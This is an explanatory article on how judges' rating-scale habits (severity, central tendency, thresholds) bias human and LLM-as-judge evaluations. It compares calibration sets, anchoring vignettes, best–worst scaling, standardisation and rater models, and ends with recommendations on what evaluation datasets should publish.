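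Krosnick and Presser prefer to replace agree–disagree, true–false and yes–no questions with direct questions such as "How helpful is this answer?", with options from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". Across eight studies, an average of 14% more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view when they had to pick between it and an alternative. That gap alone doesn't show which figure is more accurate, but Krosnick and Presser also cite evidence that direct questions are more reliable and valid. The only real drawback is having to write new options for each question. Direct questions still have thresholds between options, so they don't reduce severity or central tendency.

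### Labels and the middle category

Krosnick and Presser cite several studies in which ratings were more reliable when every point on the scale had a verbal label. Labelling every point limits the length of the scale, because it is hard to find clear words for more than about seven points. They consider seven points best in many cases, while Kutscher and Eid favour four to six.

In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested a scale that defines each category in detail and gives examples. A 3, for instance, means the translation matches the original except in unimportant details. Professional translators used this scale and an ordinary quality scale to rate social media posts in six languages. The detailed scale raised average kappa from 0.34 to 0.43 for translations into English, and from 0.52 to 0.67 for translations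 out of English.

These averages combine very different results. For Indonesian into English, kappa fell from 0.50 on the ordinary scale to 0.12 on the detailed one, while for Tamil it rose from 0.40 to 0.81. The detailed scale also covered only meaning and had four points instead of five, so the definitions may not be the main reason for the improvement.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a middle category. Critics argue that "neutral" attracts people who would rather not think, because it is easy to choose and defend, but the evidence for this is mixed. Supporters argue that some people really are neutral and some items really are middling. O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues found that people who lack a middle category tend to choose at random between its neighbours, and that including it makes ratings more valid. In an older experiment by Stember and Hyman, interviewers'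 opinions influenced the answers to two-option questions, but not when people could also choose a middle option.

Without a middle category, neutral judges have to pick a side at random, and their choices may not split evenly. Suppose 100 neutral people have to choose between a 2 and a 4. If they split evenly, their average is still 3 and the only harm is added noise. If 60 of them choose the 4 because they find positive answers more attractive, the average is 3.2, which wrongly suggests a favourable opinion. Keeping the middle category is therefore safer when judges rate items one at a time. It matters less when they compare two answers, because evenly split guesses do little harm there.

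### Training and calibration items

Another approach is to bring judges' thresholds closer together before they start. In *A Holistic Cascade System, benchmark, and Human Evaluation Protocol* (2023), a study of speech translation, annotators first practised on example pairs that the researchers had rated. One annotator still rated all the systems uniformly, and the researchers removed those ratings because they took them as a sign of insufficient training. They may have been right, but someone who heard no difference between the systems would also have rated them uniformly. Removing such annotators' ratings could make the systems seem more different than they are.

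Licht and colleagues report that judges still differ greatly in how they apply a scale after instruction and training. To correct for this, they have every judge rate the same calibration set of 1,000 machine translations into English. Each is shown beside a human translation, so anyone fluent in English can rate it, whatever other language they work in. The items cover the whole scale, and several earlier judges had agreed on their scores. If the agreed scores average 3.0 and a judge's scores on the set average 3.2, the researchers subtract 0.2 from all of that judge's other scores.

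In their main test, Licht and colleagues applied this correction to whole languages, after combining the ratings of the judges for each one. The results for five of the 14 languages translated into English show how much it can matter:

| Language | Original score | Original rank | Corrected score | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | 1 | 4.64 | 3 |
| Slovenian | 4.88 | 2 | 4.47 | 5 |
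| Bosnian | 4.75 | 3 | 4.73 | 1 |
| Portuguese | 4.61 | 5 | 4.65 | 2 |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 | 10 | 4.19 | 7 |

Nobody knew the correct scores, so Licht and colleagues compared the results with BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The correlation rose from .80 to .85. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because they had only 14 languages in each direction and themselves call BLEU scores "notoriously meaningless".

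Calibration also adds a lot of rating work. The calibration set had 1,000 items, nearly as many as the 1,012 sentences that the judges assessed in each translation direction. The method assumes that people are as strict when comparing two English sentences as when comparing sentences in different languages.

Subtracting a constant also can't correct central tendency. If three calibration items deserve 1, 3 and 5, and a judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, the averages match and the correction is zero. Licht and colleagues also tried stretching the scale, using the scores for human translations as a second fixed point. The stretched scores agreed slightly less well with BLEU (.84) and gave Georgian 0.90 on a scale that starts at 1. With enough calibration items, a researcher could instead correct each category separately, for example by replacing a judge's 4 with the average agreed score of the items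 that judge rated 4.

### Anchoring vignettes

In many surveys people can't all rate the same item, because each person is rating something about themselves, such as their health or political influence. Anchoring vignettes, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced in the early 2000s, are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate these people and themselves on the same scale, and the researcher checks where each respondent's self-rating falls among their ratings of the imaginary people.

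Suppose two people rate their own health and that of Anna, who gets out of breath on the stairs, and Ben, who goes running every week:

| | Anna | Ben | Own health |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Second respondent | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The second respondent's own rating is a point higher, but both place themselves between Anna and Ben. The difference could therefore come entirely from their thresholds.

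This conclusion assumes that people apply the same thresholds to Anna and Ben as to themselves, and that they all understand the descriptions in the same way. A common criticism is that they don't. A 25-year-old may imagine Anna as young and consider her seriously unwell, while an 80-year-old may imagine someone of 80 who is doing quite well. Their ratings of Anna would differ because they are picturing different people, and correcting their own ratings for this difference would add an error. Stating Anna's age would help, but every added detail makes the form longer and can itself be interpreted differently.

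Calibration items are preferable to vignettes whenever judges can share them, because judges can look at the items directly instead of imagining them from a description. Vignettes may still be useful when the material is private.

### Choosing the best and the worst

Researchers can also avoid rating scales. In best–worst scaling, a judge sees several items, usually four, and chooses the best and the worst. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) explains that one argument for this method is that people use rating scales differently from one another and may change how they use them after seeing more examples.

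An item's score depends only on how often judges choose it:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

If judges see an item eight times and choose it as best five times and as worst once, it scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. Scores run from −1 (always worst) to 1 (always best). *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) used these scores to measure how positive or negative phrases are.

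Choosing the best and worst of four items determines most of their order. If A is the best and D the worst, then A is better than B, C and D, and B and C are better than D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. According to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), twice as many sets of four as there are items is enough for reliable scores. For 1,000 tweets, that means 2,000 sets, and each tweet appears in eight of them on average.

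With this method, thresholds don't matter. Judge A rated the four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Judge B rated them 3, 3, 3 and 4, because their thresholds differed, but both would choose the same best and worst answers. B's choice would also identify the worst answer, which B's ratings left tied with two others.

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, using both methods. Best–worst scaling gave significantly more reliable scores than rating scales for the same number of annotations. The difference was larger when each term had about five annotations or fewer.

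However, equal numbers of annotations may not mean equal work, because each best–worst annotation involves four terms and each rating involves one. Four words take a few seconds to read, but four long chatbot answers take much longer, and a judge may have forgotten the first by the end. Best–worst scores are also relative, so a set of excellent translations and a set of terrible ones could produce identical scores. A developer therefore can't use them to decide whether a translation system is good enough to release.

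Comparing two items at a time is easier. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or simply said which of the two was better. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

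| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Simply choosing the better translation raised agreement very little. Its main advantage was that it cost less. Song and colleagues estimate the saving at about a third compared with marking errors one translation at a time. All three methods ranked the systems consistently. In questionnaires, comparisons may not save time or money. Kutscher and Eid point out that alternatives to rating scales often take people more time and effort, are less popular, and do not always produce better data.

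### Standardising each judge's scores

Once researchers have collected ratings, a common correction is to standardise them. They subtract the judge's average from each score and divide by the judge's standard deviation:

standardised score = (score − judge's average) / judge's standard deviation

Every judge's scores then have an average of 0 and the same spread. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) describes how the organisers of WMT, the machine translation competition, standardised crowd workers' scores this way before averaging them for each system.

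This works if all the judges receive equally good items, but fails badly if they don't. Suppose one judge sees only good answers and gives half of them a 4 and half a 5, while another sees only bad answers and gives half of them a 1 and half a 2.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Lower score becomes | Higher score becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who saw good answers | 4.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
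| Judge who saw bad answers | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

After standardising, the score of 4 equals the score of 1, and the score of 2 is higher than the score of 4. The two judges may have had identical thresholds, in which case the original scores needed no correction.

Random assignment gives judges similar items on average, but standardising their ratings helps only if each judge rates enough items. Suppose judges' severity has a standard deviation of 0.25, and each judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A judge's average over 10 items has a chance error of about 1/√10, or 0.32, so standardising by subtracting this average would add more error than it removed. The two errors are equal at 16 items, and standardising helps only above that number.

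Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. A judge who can barely tell the items apart may give almost everything a 3, with an occasional 2 or 4 at random. Standardising spreads out these random differences until they count as much as a careful judge's real ones.

In a crossed design, standardising is safe but may change little. In *ELQA* (Behzad, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), every judge rated answers to questions about English from all five sources, which included people and language models. Standardising did not change the ranking of the sources on either criterion. At WMT in 2018, standardising moved one Chinese-to-English system from fifth place to second, but both places were within a top group of systems that did not differ significantly.

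### Does correction improve the results?

Judge-specific models, such as the many-facet Rasch model, could handle one judge rating good answers and another rating bad ones if both also rated some of the same answers. If both gave a shared answer a 3, the model would treat them as about equally severe and keep the 4 well above the 1. Without shared answers, a model that assumed both batches were equally good would lead to the same mistake as standardising. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies this kind of model to ratings of summaries to separate quality from judges' severity and central tendency.

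How much standardising helps depends heavily on how researchers assign items to raters. In Riley and colleagues' simulated translation evaluations, it usually made the system rankings only a little more stable when one translator rated every system's version of a document and the translators shared the work equally. It helped much more when the workload was very uneven or the assignment was unrestricted. Riley and colleagues recommend it only "weakly" because it helps most with designs they advise against.

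In the unrestricted simulations, just giving all translators the same average score worked almost as well as full standardisation. Most of the improvement there seems to have come from correcting severity, and little from correcting spread.

Correcting for judges' severity can also change which system wins. *CompanionBench* (2026) tests chatbots as emotional companions, with three language models as judges. On English conversations, the most lenient judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was 0.95 points more generous than the most severe, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was also one of the chatbots tested, and it ranked first on the uncorrected averages. After correction, GPT-5.5 ranked first and Opus 4.8 fell to second or third, depending on the method. On Chinese conversations the judges were only 0.61 points apart, too little to put the wrong chatbot first.

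The uncorrected figure is a "cross-family mean", which suggests that it left out each judge's scores for chatbots from its own developer. If so, the mean for Opus 4.8 excluded scores from the most severe judge, Opus 4.8 itself, while the mean for GPT-5.5 included them. The two remaining judges for Opus 4.8 were lenient by an average of (0.477 − 0.008)/2, or 0.23 points. For GPT-5.5, the average was (0.477 − 0.469)/2, which is practically zero. Excluding scores to prevent favouritism could therefore give some models an unfair advantage.

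Both of *CompanionBench*'s corrections rank GPT-5.5 first, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both assume that a judge is equally severe towards every chatbot. This assumption fails if a judge favours one chatbot's style. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* criticises another common assumption, that the quality of items follows a bell curve, because the real distribution may be lopsided or have several clusters.

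More detailed models of judges can make rankings more stable, though not necessarily more accurate. *STABLEVAL* (2026) uses 6,710 judgements by 65 people of answers from MT-Bench, a chatbot test. The judges were unanimous on only 16.6% of the answers. When the researchers ranked six systems repeatedly with different subsets of judges, a model of the judges' reliability gave the most stable rankings. The Dawid–Skene method came second and majority voting last.

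Other tests found little or no effect. Sunkavalli found no clear reordering of automated judges, but his test could have missed reversals of up to about 0.11 on his agreement coefficient. He concludes that severity clearly matters when people use scores as absolute marks, but that he could not show that it matters for comparing judges. Kutscher and Eid cite studies that found that response styles in questionnaires usually have a negligible effect if they are unrelated or only weakly related to the measured trait.

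Correction matters more when automated judges share the bias of the people they are compared with. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives a mathematical condition under which human errors do not change how a measure ranks automated judges. In its experiments, human errors had little effect on how reliably that measure ranked judges. But the researchers created the judges by adding random changes to error-free human ratings, so the judges' errors were unrelated to the human ones. That may not be true of real automated judges.

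These tests concern scores and rankings, so they don't show whether corrected ratings produce better classifiers or reward models. To find out, a developer could train one model on the original ratings and another on the corrected ones, then test both on items whose answers are known independently of the ratings. Testing them on corrected ratings would favour the model trained on those ratings, even if the correction was wrong.

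### When a threshold is an opinion

All these corrections treat differences between judges' thresholds as errors. But two judges may disagree about whether a joke is hateful because they have different views of what is acceptable. Adjusting both to an average threshold would then replace two sincere opinions with one that perhaps neither judge holds.

The model may also misrepresent people who disagree about more than the threshold. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model, rather than the model to fit the data. A judge who finds different comments hateful than the other judges do will fit badly, and researchers often remove such judges. Some of them will have been careless, but others may belong to a minority that sees something the majority misses.

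Advising judges to use the full scale can also distort their ratings. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) suggests that if the scores of a judge or a group don't rise with the severity of the items, researchers should look for response biases and encourage the judges to use the full scale. This may help a judge who avoids the ends of the scale out of habit. But a group that considers few of the items dangerous would have to exaggerate to follow the advice, and a judge who sees only mild items would learn to spread them across the whole scale, which is range-equalising bias.

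Uncorrected labels don't preserve opinion either. Suppose half of a website's users would call a certain joke hateful. If only three judges rate it, they may all agree that it is hateful or all agree that it isn't, depending on whether they happen to be strict or lenient. A model with a threshold for each judge can estimate how the whole panel would have voted, without assuming that any judge is wrong. Differences of opinion are lost only if the researcher then publishes a single corrected label and discards the thresholds. Choosing a threshold for removing comments is a policy decision that a statistical model can't make for the website.

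A model can also account for annotators who see the subject differently. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* sorts annotators into groups with similar perspectives on racism and gives every text a separate score for each group. Annotators still have individual thresholds within their group, and it is still unclear what those thresholds mean.

Several kinds of evidence could help separate habits from opinions:

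| Test | If the threshold is a habit | If it is an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Rate something unrelated, such as the sharpness of photographs | The judge shows the same leaning | The leaning is limited to hate speech |
| Ask "Is this acceptable?" instead of "Is this hateful?" | The judge still favours the same answer, such as "yes" | The judge changes the answer and keeps the verdict |
| Compare comments about different groups | The threshold shifts by a similar amount for all of them | The threshold may shift more for some groups |

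No single test can settle whether a difference in ratings comes from habit or opinion. Someone with strict moral views may be strict about comments on every group, and a lenient judge will reach the same verdict when the question is reversed, whether or not the leniency is a habit. Repeating the ratings a month later would help even less. It can only show that the difference is not random error, since habits and opinions can both last that long.

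Giving judges a precise definition of "hateful" can also help explain why their thresholds differ. If the thresholds then converge, the judges had probably understood the word differently. If a judge understands the definition but rejects it, the disagreement is about values. The researcher can still ask that judge to apply the definition, but should not present the resulting labels as the judge's own opinion.

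### What a dataset should publish

To check for these biases, other researchers need the individual ratings, among other information. An average of 3 could come from three judges who all chose 3 or from judges who chose 1, 3 and 5. Song and colleagues say they are releasing their translations with all three annotations, and Riley and colleagues have published nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments.

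Each rating also needs an identifier for the judge. Without one, researchers cannot estimate each judge's severity, check whether judges rated items in common, or see that one person supplied half of the top scores. A code can replace the judge's name, but a long series of judgements about race or religion could still reveal that person's views. Judges should therefore know in advance what the researchers will publish.

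The record of display order should include which answer appeared first and which items the judge had already seen. If a dataset's creators shuffle the answers after collecting the ratings, they should publish the original order too. Researchers can also use the sequence of items to look for contrast effects and fatigue.

The exact answer options also matter, including their labels and any middle or "unsure" option, as does whether some answers led to extra questions. The simplest way to provide these details is to include a copy of the form and instructions. Someone with only the finished labels from Kern and colleagues' five layouts could not have known that the form caused some of the differences.
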